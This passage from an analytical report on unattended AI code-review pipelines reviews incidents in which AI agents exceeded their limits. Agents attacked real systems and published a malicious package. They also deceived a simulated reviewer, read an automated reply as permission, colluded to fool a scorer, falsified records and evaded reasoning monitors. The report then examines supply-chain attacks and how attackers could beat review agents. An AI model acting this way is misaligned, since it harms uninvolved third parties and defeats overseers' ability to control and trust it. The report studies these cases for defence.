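| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine out of 43 is not a reliable rate because the runs influenced each other. One agent left accounts and instructions in public for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. In addition, most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's long effort.

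The conditions were also unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In a number of runs, an error in the task made going outside the exercise appear to be the only way to succeed. The error does not explain every case, because some agents also went outside the exercise when given correct instructions.

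AISI found no resulting harm, but it says several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being careful. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when a general security alert flagged unusual traffic, and stopped the runs within about an hour.

A later experiment weakens the explanation that Mythos 5 mistook a real person for part of the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI edited the model's summary of its progress to state that the target was a real person with no link to the evaluation. Mythos 5 attacked as often as before. It sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead. Anthropic replied that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

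### When an automated reply counts as permission

AISI found similar behaviour in a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, this time entirely in simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of its runs, Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

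AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers for this test as well. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI also gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. The 29.2% figure is therefore a poor measure of the agent's everyday conduct, because the agent had been told at the start that the obvious methods had failed. In the attack that Punto Informatico describes, Astra deceived a simulated reviewer into approving malicious code.

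Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, while the two older models never asked. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

In an unattended pipeline, nearly every reply an agent receives comes from a machine. A company might write a standard reply such as "carry on as you think best" to keep agents from getting stuck, and an agent could read it as consent to something the company would never allow. A standard reply that denies permission is safer.

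After AISI rewrote the task to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. AISI's main doubt about its results is that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them.

### A malicious package that ran on 15 systems

An agent that exceeds its task can harm other companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI during a hacking exercise. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked credentials that the agent then used to get into more of that company's systems.

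Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left a connection open by mistake. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against misuse.

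The owners of the 15 systems had no part in the test, and for them it was an ordinary supply-chain attack. Waiting a day before installing new packages would have protected them, because PyPI's security systems removed the package long before a day had passed.

Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. It has since withdrawn that judgement and says it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now blames biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

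An agent's biased reasoning can also mislead the system that checks it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. A review agent that reads the coding agent's explanation of a change could make the same mistake. But Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught these behaviours. The classifiers behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents.

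### The same rules with a new model

Clinton's incident agent contacted its colleague only after a model upgrade, although its permissions had not changed. The tests also show large differences between models under the same conditions.

| Test | Model | Share of runs with a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's supply-chain simulation | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
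| Anthropic's replay of the attack on the open-source project | Mythos 5 | 83% |
| | Three other models | 0% to 13% |
| Anthropic's simulated copy of the package incident | Mythos 5 | About 80% |
| | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | About 30% |

The replay figures come from Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Each replay started from one point in the original run, so 83% is the chance that Mythos 5 attacked after reaching that point. Percentages from different tests are not comparable, but the ranking within each test is informative.

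The newest model performed worst in AISI's simulation, while the newer models did better in Anthropic's copy of the package incident. A company therefore cannot assume that an upgrade will make its agents follow instructions more closely. If it let a review agent approve changes after months of good results, those results came from the old model and may not hold for the new one. After an upgrade, the company should return the agent to observe-only mode until it has tested the new model.

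### Agents that organised themselves

The largest known case of agents working together without permission happened at OpenAI in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated it with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hacking test for which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared internal service. Between 8 and 13 July, they posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

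Errors in the test had made many of these agents' tasks impossible to complete. The agents worked together to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR thinks they did this mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents divided up the work. One became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group. Together, the agents reached milestones that METR believes none could have reached alone.

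A required check in a pipeline does the same job as that scorer. A coding agent that cannot make a test pass has a reason to look for a way around it, and agents working on hundreds of other changes face the same test. If one agent finds a weakness and can tell the others, a single bad merge can become hundreds. Using a different model for review makes shared blind spots less likely, but offers little protection if the coding agent can message the review agent and persuade it to cooperate.

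In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents also falsified part of the record of what they did, always on a small scale. A company that checks a sample of automated approvals afterwards therefore needs records from a system the agents cannot write to.

METR's numbers are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

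Anthropic found no coordination in its own incidents, in which agents worked alone. But the Mythos 5 agents in AISI's test shared accounts, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI's models. In both the OpenAI and AISI cases, separate sandboxes failed to isolate the agents because they could all reach the same outside service. Cline's sorting agent and release job had a similar weakness because they shared a cache.

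### How often it happens in ordinary work

In all these tests, agents were told to attack something, which coding agents are almost never asked to do. Anthropic considers the behaviour seen in them unlikely in ordinary use and says its released products have safeguards that the tests lacked. The rates above would therefore be a poor forecast for routine coding work.

A simulation by OpenAI is closer to ordinary work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a company whose agents carried out 10,000 tasks a day would see about six serious flags a day.

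In the flagged cases, Astra:

- took a service credential and used it to read Slack messages;
- changed a deployment script to get around a production safeguard;
- created users directly in a database, bypassing the application's access controls;
- scheduled an automation after turning off approval for individual actions.

Only the changed script would likely appear in a pull request, so a review agent that reads code changes would probably never see the other three, however good it was at finding flaws. The company would need to control and record what the coding agent does while it works.

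Astra did better than the older Sol in OpenAI's simulation but worse in AISI's. Both results can be right, because a model may break fewer rules in everyday tasks and still go further beyond its instructions when it can't complete a hard one. OpenAI's safety overview says Astra is less likely than Sol to violate restrictions overall. But OpenAI also found that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

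Real incidents support some concern about ordinary tasks. An agent deleted PocketOS's database, and a research-only agent merged code at Bashi AI. Both were doing routine work, and neither had been told to attack anything.

### What the developers and AISI changed

OpenAI played down its agent's part in AISI's July test. According to The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, the company replied that both actions amounted to going online in ways the instructions prohibited. It promised to work with other laboratories and testers on safer methods for high-risk tests. OpenAI has since said in *Path to Astra* that a model as capable as Astra needs protection against both misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model itself. Punto Informatico links OpenAI's decision to suspend the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra to the same worry about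 whether safeguards will work.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs that Claude had reached the internet. It has since strengthened its test environments and monitoring, and set requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It also widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as the four it now knows about. It gave METR access to investigate independently.

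AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an agent while it runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes the same plans. Such blocking would suit an unattended pipeline well, since a person may not see an alert until hours after the deployment.

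Network limits alone may not contain an agent that keeps trying to finish its task. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. The newer model needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. AISI had told the models to take control, switched off their safeguards, and put no defenders on the network, so the test measured ability rather than disobedience. The result still suggests that a company should have people or an automatic system monitoring its network limits, in addition to the limits themselves.

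AISI is also checking that agents can solve its tasks by the intended route. Companies could take a similar precaution with little effort by letting a coding agent report that a task is impossible and stop without penalty. This option matters because, in Anthropic's fourth incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abort its task and could not.

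## State-backed and criminal attackers

The agents in the AISI and OpenAI tests had been told to hack something and went too far. Human attackers choose their own targets. They differ in how long they can wait and how many false identities they can maintain, which affects how much they gain when a company removes human approval.

### What attackers want from a pipeline

| Aim | What the attacker needs | How long the attack must stay hidden |
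|---|---|---|
| Espionage | A backdoor in software that particular organisations use | Months or years |
| Sabotage | The power to delete or change live systems | Until the attacker chooses to act |
| Money | Cryptocurrency, payment data or files worth a ransom | Often only hours |
| Resale of access | Passwords, tokens and keys that still work | Until a buyer has used them |

An intelligence service can pay skilled staff to work on one target for years without earning anything from it. Criminals usually need a quicker return, so they try many companies and exploit whichever ones they can break into. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. This person downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code.

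State-backed and criminal attackers overlap, because some governments also steal money. Removing human approval of code changes could help both. A spy would no longer need to win a colleague's trust to get a change approved, and a thief could finish stealing before anyone looked at the change.

### SolarWinds

Between March and June 2020, the US company SolarWinds released versions of its Orion network-monitoring software that contained a backdoor. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruders added the backdoor in the automated build system, where code goes after review, and never modified the source code repository.

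CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains that malware on the build server replaced one source file while Orion was being compiled, then restored the original. The malware also checked that its version would not break the build, since a failure would have made developers investigate.

The intruders had been inside SolarWinds for at least nine months before they tested the method in October 2019, and for at least 14 months before the first compromised release. SolarWinds identified three likely ways they got in but could not determine which one they used.

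Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them through the backdoor. Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021) counts nine federal agencies and 100 companies as victims of the whole campaign, which also exploited other systems. The White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (April 2021) blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. It stated that US intelligence agencies had high confidence in this attribution, but did not include their evidence. It also warned that the SVR could have spied on or disrupted more than 16,000 computer systems.

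An unattended pipeline would have made little difference to this attack, because a human reviewer and a review agent would both have seen clean code. SolarWinds now defends against such tampering mainly by building its software in three separate environments, each with different credentials, and comparing the results. This doesn't depend on a reviewer, so an unattended pipeline could do the same. However, if the pipeline's agents could change the build servers, an intruder could also reach those servers through the agents' accounts.

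### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools, and several versions of Linux load part of it when they run their remote login service. In February 2024, a contributor using the name Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on those systems without logging in.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the start of the preparation to October 2021, when Jia Tan sent the project a harmless first change. The maintainer, Lasse Collin, was unpaid and struggling to keep up. In 2022, people using at least two other names complained about delays and pressed him to hand over control. Many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else online, so the identities were probably false. By the end of that year, Jia Tan could merge changes directly.

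Human review then failed in several ways. Jia Tan could merge changes alone and hid most of the backdoor in binary test files, which a reviewer could not read as ordinary code. Another part was only in the release archive, so nobody could have found it by reviewing the repository. Jia Tan also disabled a security feature with a typo, which Collin probably missed.

Software developer Andres Freund (2024) discovered the attack after noticing that logins used a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool reported errors, as he describes in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. In his test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He published his findings 34 days after the first compromised release. By then, the affected versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux.

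AI approval would probably have made this attack easier. Jia Tan spent about 14 months earning the right to merge changes, but a newcomer could get code merged much sooner if a review agent judged only the code. A company can prevent this by requiring a person to approve outside contributors' changes.

Complaints would not have worn down a compulsory AI reviewer, and it would have checked every change Jia Tan made, even after Jia Tan became a maintainer. It might have caught the typing error, but it would have been less likely to find the backdoor in the test files. It would not have seen the part of the backdoor that was only in the release archive. Building packages directly from the repository would have left that part out, and Arch Linux switched to this method when the attack was discovered.

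An automated system could have flagged the half-second delay if someone had set a sensitive enough alert. A coding agent assigned to fix slow logins might also have worked around the delay without investigating the cause.

Neither *Timeline of the xz open source attack* nor Freund identifies the people behind Jia Tan. The attack took more than two years to prepare, which suggests a well-funded group but is not evidence that a particular government was responsible.

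### The axios packages

On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript package that programs use to send web requests. Each version installed a second package containing a backdoor for Windows, macOS and Linux. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacker had taken over a maintainer's account and that the attack lasted from 00:21 to 03:20 UTC.

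The two affected release lines together normally get more than 183 million downloads a week, or over 3 million in three hours. The number of victims was probably far lower, because many projects pin an older version.

Larsen and colleagues at Google attribute the attack to UNC1069, a group linked to North Korea that mainly seeks money. The backdoor was an updated version of malware the group had used before, and the attacker's server had received connections from a relay the group had used. VPNCentral's *North Korea-linked hackers likely used the Axios npm compromise* reports that CrowdStrike also blamed a North Korean group, with moderate confidence. Agreement between the two companies makes the attribution more credible, though both may have relied on the same malware and servers.

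AI approval at axios would have made no difference, because the attacker used a stolen account to publish the packages. But AI approval at companies that use axios would have made them easier to attack. The three hours fell outside normal office hours in Europe and the Americas, when few developers there would have been updating packages by hand, but an agent can install updates all night.

Waiting a day before installing new releases would have protected these companies. Larsen and colleagues also advised companies to pause deployments of any package that relied on axios. A company with an unattended pipeline can follow such advice at night only if it has someone on call or an automatic rule that responds to security alerts.

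### Workers hired under false identities

North Korea also gets its workers hired by the companies they steal from. They use stolen identities to apply for remote jobs, and accomplices in the United States keep the company laptops so that the workers appear to be there. The US Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes one scheme that used at least 80 stolen identities, placed workers at more than 100 US companies and brought in more than $5 million. According to an indictment reported by SecurityWeek, another operation brought in at least $88 million over six years.

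The workers earn salaries, but some also steal. The Justice Department says they have taken export-controlled military technology, and SecurityWeek reports allegations that some threatened to publish their employers' source code unless the employers paid.

Prosecutors accuse one worker, Kim Kwang Jin, of altering his employer's product. According to BleepingComputer's *US disrupts North Korean IT worker "laptop farm" scheme in 16 states*, Kim joined a blockchain company in Atlanta in December 2020. In March 2022, he allegedly changed the code of two smart contracts, programs that move cryptocurrency automatically. The change enabled a theft of about $740,000. The Justice Department puts the total stolen from the company at more than $900,000.

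An unattended pipeline would make this kind of attack easier. A false employee already has write access and could spend months learning what the review agent misses. They could then get the final change deployed without a colleague approving it or asking why it was needed.

This attacker could also get around human review. Two false employees at the same company could satisfy a two-person rule by approving each other's changes. Requiring a review agent's approval as well would add an obstacle, because the agent cannot be a hired accomplice. A company that relies on human approval must verify that the person using each account is who they claim to be.

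### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

AI can also do much of the attacker's work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group the company calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions, though it may have missed others.

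Anthropic has "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind the campaign, according to a quotation in *AI as Cyberattacker* by security writer Bruce Schneier.

The group told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security company with a test, and divided the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A review agent that sees only one change at a time could likewise miss an attack spread across several harmless-looking changes.

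Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes checking its findings and approving the next step. People still approved the most important decisions, such as whether to exploit a weakness and which data to take. Claude's work needed checking because it sometimes invented results or claimed to have passwords that did not work.

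Outside experts questioned the account. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other defenders recognise the same attacker. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report a "marketing stunt". *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also says the report is short on the details expected in a good incident report. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who complained that the report gave no hint of what the attribution was based on.

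Outsiders cannot check the attribution or the 80% to 90% estimate, although these objections do not show that the account is false. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, so it has a commercial interest in how people see the threat.

### Attackers and AI agents in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group that automated even more of its work. Anthropic says its evidence is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the SVR hackers behind the SolarWinds hack. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole a software development kit for a drone's vision system.

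Its agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. If a product did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection. This report gives outsiders more to check than the one on GTG-1002, because it names the malware and has a section for indicators of compromise. In July 2026, Microsoft had also described one of the methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi.

Criminals have also become faster. Anthropic reports that suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours. The intruders at Mandiant's client had taken up to three days to do much the same. The victims had different defences, so the comparison does not measure how much time AI saved.

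In another breach, affiliates stole data belonging to about 200 customers of a software provider. They also took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Larsen and colleagues report that TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, also steals credentials for later extortion. They warn that hundreds of thousands of secrets from recent attacks could be in circulation. Any that still work could let other criminals into a pipeline.

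Attackers also target AI systems. Anthropic lists prompt injection of LiteLLM and OpenClaw installations among the methods of opportunistic attackers. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole companies' keys to AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A company should therefore protect the key its agents use to reach a model as carefully as its other credentials, and set an alert for unusual use.

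Anthropic chose the most notable cases and can see only what people do with Claude, so these cases do not show how common such attacks are. They do make it harder to identify an attacker by skill. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and found that high-risk attackers now stand out by how they coordinate AI systems rather than by technical skill. According to CyberScoop, the company also believes AI has removed the advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. An elaborate attack on a pipeline is therefore weaker evidence that a government was involved than it was at the time of SolarWinds.

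### How removing human approval helps an attacker

None of the four main cases depended on getting malicious code past an AI reviewer. GTG-1002 and the Russian group used AI as a tool, and Anthropic's accounts of them (November 2025 and September 2026) do not describe an attack on a pipeline where AI alone approved merges. The effect of such a pipeline on an attacker's chances can therefore only be inferred.

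Attackers probably benefit from being able to keep trying when an agent reviews the code. A human reviewer who finds a backdoor in a pull request will distrust its author from then on, but a review agent may assess the next attempt without taking the first into account. If the agent stops 98% of malicious changes and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 64% after 50 attempts and 87% after 100.

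A company can limit this by suspending an account after one malicious change and having a person investigate. The attacker then needs a new identity for each attempt.

| Identities available, with one attempt each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 80 | 80% |

Suspension would therefore work well against a criminal with a few accounts but less well against a government that can supply dozens. The last row uses 80, the number of stolen identities in the North Korean scheme, though getting 80 people hired at one company would be much harder than spreading them across 100 companies. Suspension also fails if the attacker can test the same review agent privately, as the Russian group did with security products.

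Jia Tan's good record helped the XZ attack succeed. Even a review agent that never grows suspicious of a contributor could avoid becoming more trusting, and examine their hundredth change as strictly as their first.

Attackers also benefit when many companies use the same model to review code. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 2% chance of missing a given backdoor. If their reviewers fail independently, about 20 will miss it. If they all use one model and always fail together, there is a 2% chance that all 1,000 will miss it and a 98% chance that none will. The average is 20 either way, but an attacker who can test backdoors on the model first will use only one that all 1,000 will miss.

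The real effect would be smaller, because companies give their reviewers different instructions and add different scanners. The attacker would also need a way to submit the change at each company, unless the change was in a package they all used. At SolarWinds, by contrast, attackers reached thousands of customers by altering one build system. An attacker could deliberately create a similar shared weakness by poisoning a model.

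Removing human approval also gives defenders less time to find malicious code. Freund had 34 days to find the XZ backdoor before the compromised versions spread widely, partly because Linux distributions test new software before general release. An unattended pipeline that installed each new version immediately could have run the backdoor for most of that time.

Staged rollouts and waiting periods for new packages can recover some of that time. Neither would stop an intruder who already had administrator rights in the cloud, so an alert about those rights would need to reach someone well within three hours.

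### What defenders gain from automation

AI can review every change, including those that tired or overloaded people would barely read. This matters most for small projects such as XZ Utils, where one volunteer had too much to check. An attacker must then get every part of an attack past the AI reviewer, although a reviewer that misses a part once may miss it again.

A pipeline run by agents can also keep fuller records. The SolarWinds intruders had access for nearly two years before the attack became public, and the company could not determine what was in some of the files the intruders had moved. If a pipeline records each command, file and approval, investigators can trace a bad change much faster. AI can help search these records, as Claude did when Anthropic investigated GTG-1002.

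Faster patching helps against both spies and criminals. When SolarWinds released a clean version of Orion, each customer had to install it, and the company paid outside specialists to help them. An unattended pipeline could test and deploy such a fix within hours, even on a weekend. But it might also install a malicious update labeled as an urgent security fix, because urgent fixes usually skip the waiting period for new releases.

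A company can get most of these benefits and keep human approval. A review agent can check every change and record its findings while a person makes the final decision. Human approval slows repairs, but the delay for an urgent fix may be only a few minutes if someone is on call.

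## Why companies require a person's approval and when they waive it

Human approval takes time on every change, but it helps only when the reviewer stops a bad one. Some companies and open-source projects require it anyway, often for reasons that have little to do with attackers.

### Companies and projects that insist on a person

Docusign, which makes software for signing agreements online, holds human reviewers accountable for all code that reaches production, although AI helped create about three-quarters of its new code. IT Brew's *How Docusign is leaning in on AI (and code review and champions)* quotes the company's technology chief, Sagnik Nandy, as saying that a human "still is responsible." When one of Docusign's agents finds an error in live systems, it passes the problem to a coding agent, which writes and tests a fix. A person then reviews the fix.

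LLVM, an open-source project that develops compilers (tools that turn source code into programs), is stricter. It bans agents from acting in its online spaces without human approval and automated reviewers from posting comments that no person has checked. These rules are meant to save reviewers' time. According to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, poor AI-assisted contributions increased during 2025, so a human author must now vouch that each contribution is worth reviewing.

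The Linux kernel's developers give a legal reason for requiring a person's approval. Contributors sign a certificate confirming that they have the right to submit their code, and the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* states that only humans can sign it. The person who submits AI-generated code must also review all of it. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports that Sasha Levin, who pushed for the written rules, did not commit to enforcing them.

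Both projects' rules make a person responsible for each contribution, but they offer little protection against a dishonest contributor. Someone like Jia Tan, who was behind the XZ backdoor, could follow the rules and still submit malicious code.

### What Amazon says about its outages

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had started requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated the claim, which Amazon denies.

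The report followed four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that the Financial Times saw an internal document that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents. Someone deleted that reference before managers met to discuss the outages. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to add "controlled friction" to deployments that affect the most critical parts of the shop.

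Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. It denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI. It also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

The sign-off rule is therefore unconfirmed. Treadwell may still have planned extra checks on critical systems, since these could apply to all engineers, not only those who use AI. Amazon's account of the cause is less convincing, because it calls the one AI-related incident "unrelated to AI" but also says an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon has confirmed that it introduced a different human check after the Kiro disruption, compulsory peer review for production access.

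### Why other companies waive it

Companies that waive human approval mostly share Monperrus's view that reviewers cannot keep up with agents' output. Human review can also decline without a formal decision to drop it. IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* describes a Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study of one mid-sized company. As AI pull requests increased, the share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) reports on a survey by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. Most teams in the survey said they often ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line. The survey also found almost twice as many critical faults in AI-generated code in production as in peer-reviewed human code.

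Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* warns that overloaded reviewers start approving changes after a glance, and argues that a deliberate policy is safer than drifting into this. Intercom's agent refuses to approve large changes, so engineers have to split them up, and anyone can still ask for a human review. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, AI wrote and approved 497 changes that went to production.

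Intercom also reports that its teams reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. These rates compare changes by who wrote them, not by who approved them. Agents now drive more than 93% of Intercom's pull requests, so the few that people still write may be unusually difficult.

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, receives more than 400 pull requests a week in its largest repository. They used to take an average of 29 hours to merge, and human reviewers approved over half without a comment. Vercel now uses an AI classifier to label each change as high or low risk, and an agent approves the low-risk ones. The average time to merge has fallen to 10.9 hours, according to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*.

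Vercel introduced the system in three stages. It first had the classifier label changes without affecting them, then showed engineers the reasons for each label, and only then let the classifier trigger approvals. The company also set limits in advance and would have stopped the rollout if reverts had reached three times their usual rate of 1.7%.

Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that merged without human review and two of the 513 that people reviewed. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the two groups may have differed because engineers chose which changes to have reviewed. The only rollback linked to an incident followed a change that the classifier had marked as high-risk and a person had approved.

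Fewer routine reviews may have helped people concentrate on risky changes. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, although the classifier's warnings may also have prompted reviewers to look for problems. Vercel reports that the classifier marks 92% of security changes as high-risk. Unless a separate rule requires review, the other 8% could merge without a person seeing them.

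Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes a similar system for a limited set of low-risk changes. Anthropic's risk tiers serve the same purpose, and *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the goal as spending as little human time on review as possible without increasing reverts or incidents. AWS is more cautious. It accepts that automated checks may be enough for many low-risk changes, but it recommends human approval for most pull requests and a second human approval before production.

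### What audit and payment rules require

SOC 2 criterion CC8.1 requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve changes to its systems, but does not require a second person to approve them. The company describes its own controls, and an auditor checks whether they meet the criterion and work as described. If the description says that a second engineer approves every change, the company needs to revise it before letting an agent take over that approval.

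Vercel interprets its compliance duties the same way and argues that its classifier improves the records. When human review was mandatory, 52% of approvals had no documentation, while every change now has a written risk assessment. Auditors therefore have more to read, but a model can write a plausible explanation for a wrong rating.

Intercom consulted its auditor, Schellman, before expanding AI approval, but quotes no opinion from the firm. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a user of the compliance service Vanta asks whether anyone has passed an audit with AI-only reviews, and how to keep automated merges from failing Vanta's tests. Auditors also need to know who made each decision, which Bashi AI's approval records could not show.

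The payment card industry's standard, PCI DSS 4.0.1, is more specific. Requirement 6.2.3, quoted by Cloudaware, requires companies to review custom software for vulnerabilities before releasing it. This review can be automated. If people do it, WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* adds that the reviewer must know secure coding and review techniques and must not be the code's author, and that management must approve the code before release.

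The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* explains that "management" can mean anyone formally responsible for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code. A manual review therefore involves at least three people, including the author, but a fully automated review does not have to. The company still needs documented approval from authorised parties for each production change under requirement 6.5.1. The standard does not specify whether an AI agent can be an authorised party, so a company should ask its assessor before relying on an agent's approval.

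### EU reporting duties and product liability

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, does not require a person to approve each code change. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. A backdoor that an attacker inserted into a product through its pipeline could count as a severe incident.

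| Report to the authorities | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the fuller notification |

An unattended pipeline might repair the fault within minutes, but the company would still have to report it. The company therefore needs records of what happened and someone available at weekends who can recognise a reportable event. Most of the Act's other duties, including its security requirements for products, apply from 11 December 2027. The Act would usually not cover an ordinary shopping website, but it could cover a phone app from the same shop.

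The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. People can claim compensation if a defect causes death, injury, damage to property or destruction of personal data, without having to prove that the manufacturer was careless. EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply to products placed on the market after that date.

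The directive does not require human review either, and a careful reviewer's approval would not free a manufacturer from liability for a defective product. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by a later update if it controlled that update, so a company could face a claim if its agent deploys a faulty one. The directive covers only certain kinds of harm, however. Customers could have a claim if an update erased their family photos, but the theft of their data would not be enough by itself.

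Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and may presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. That evidence could include test results and approval records, whether a person or an agent approved the code.

### Whether insurers exclude losses caused by AI

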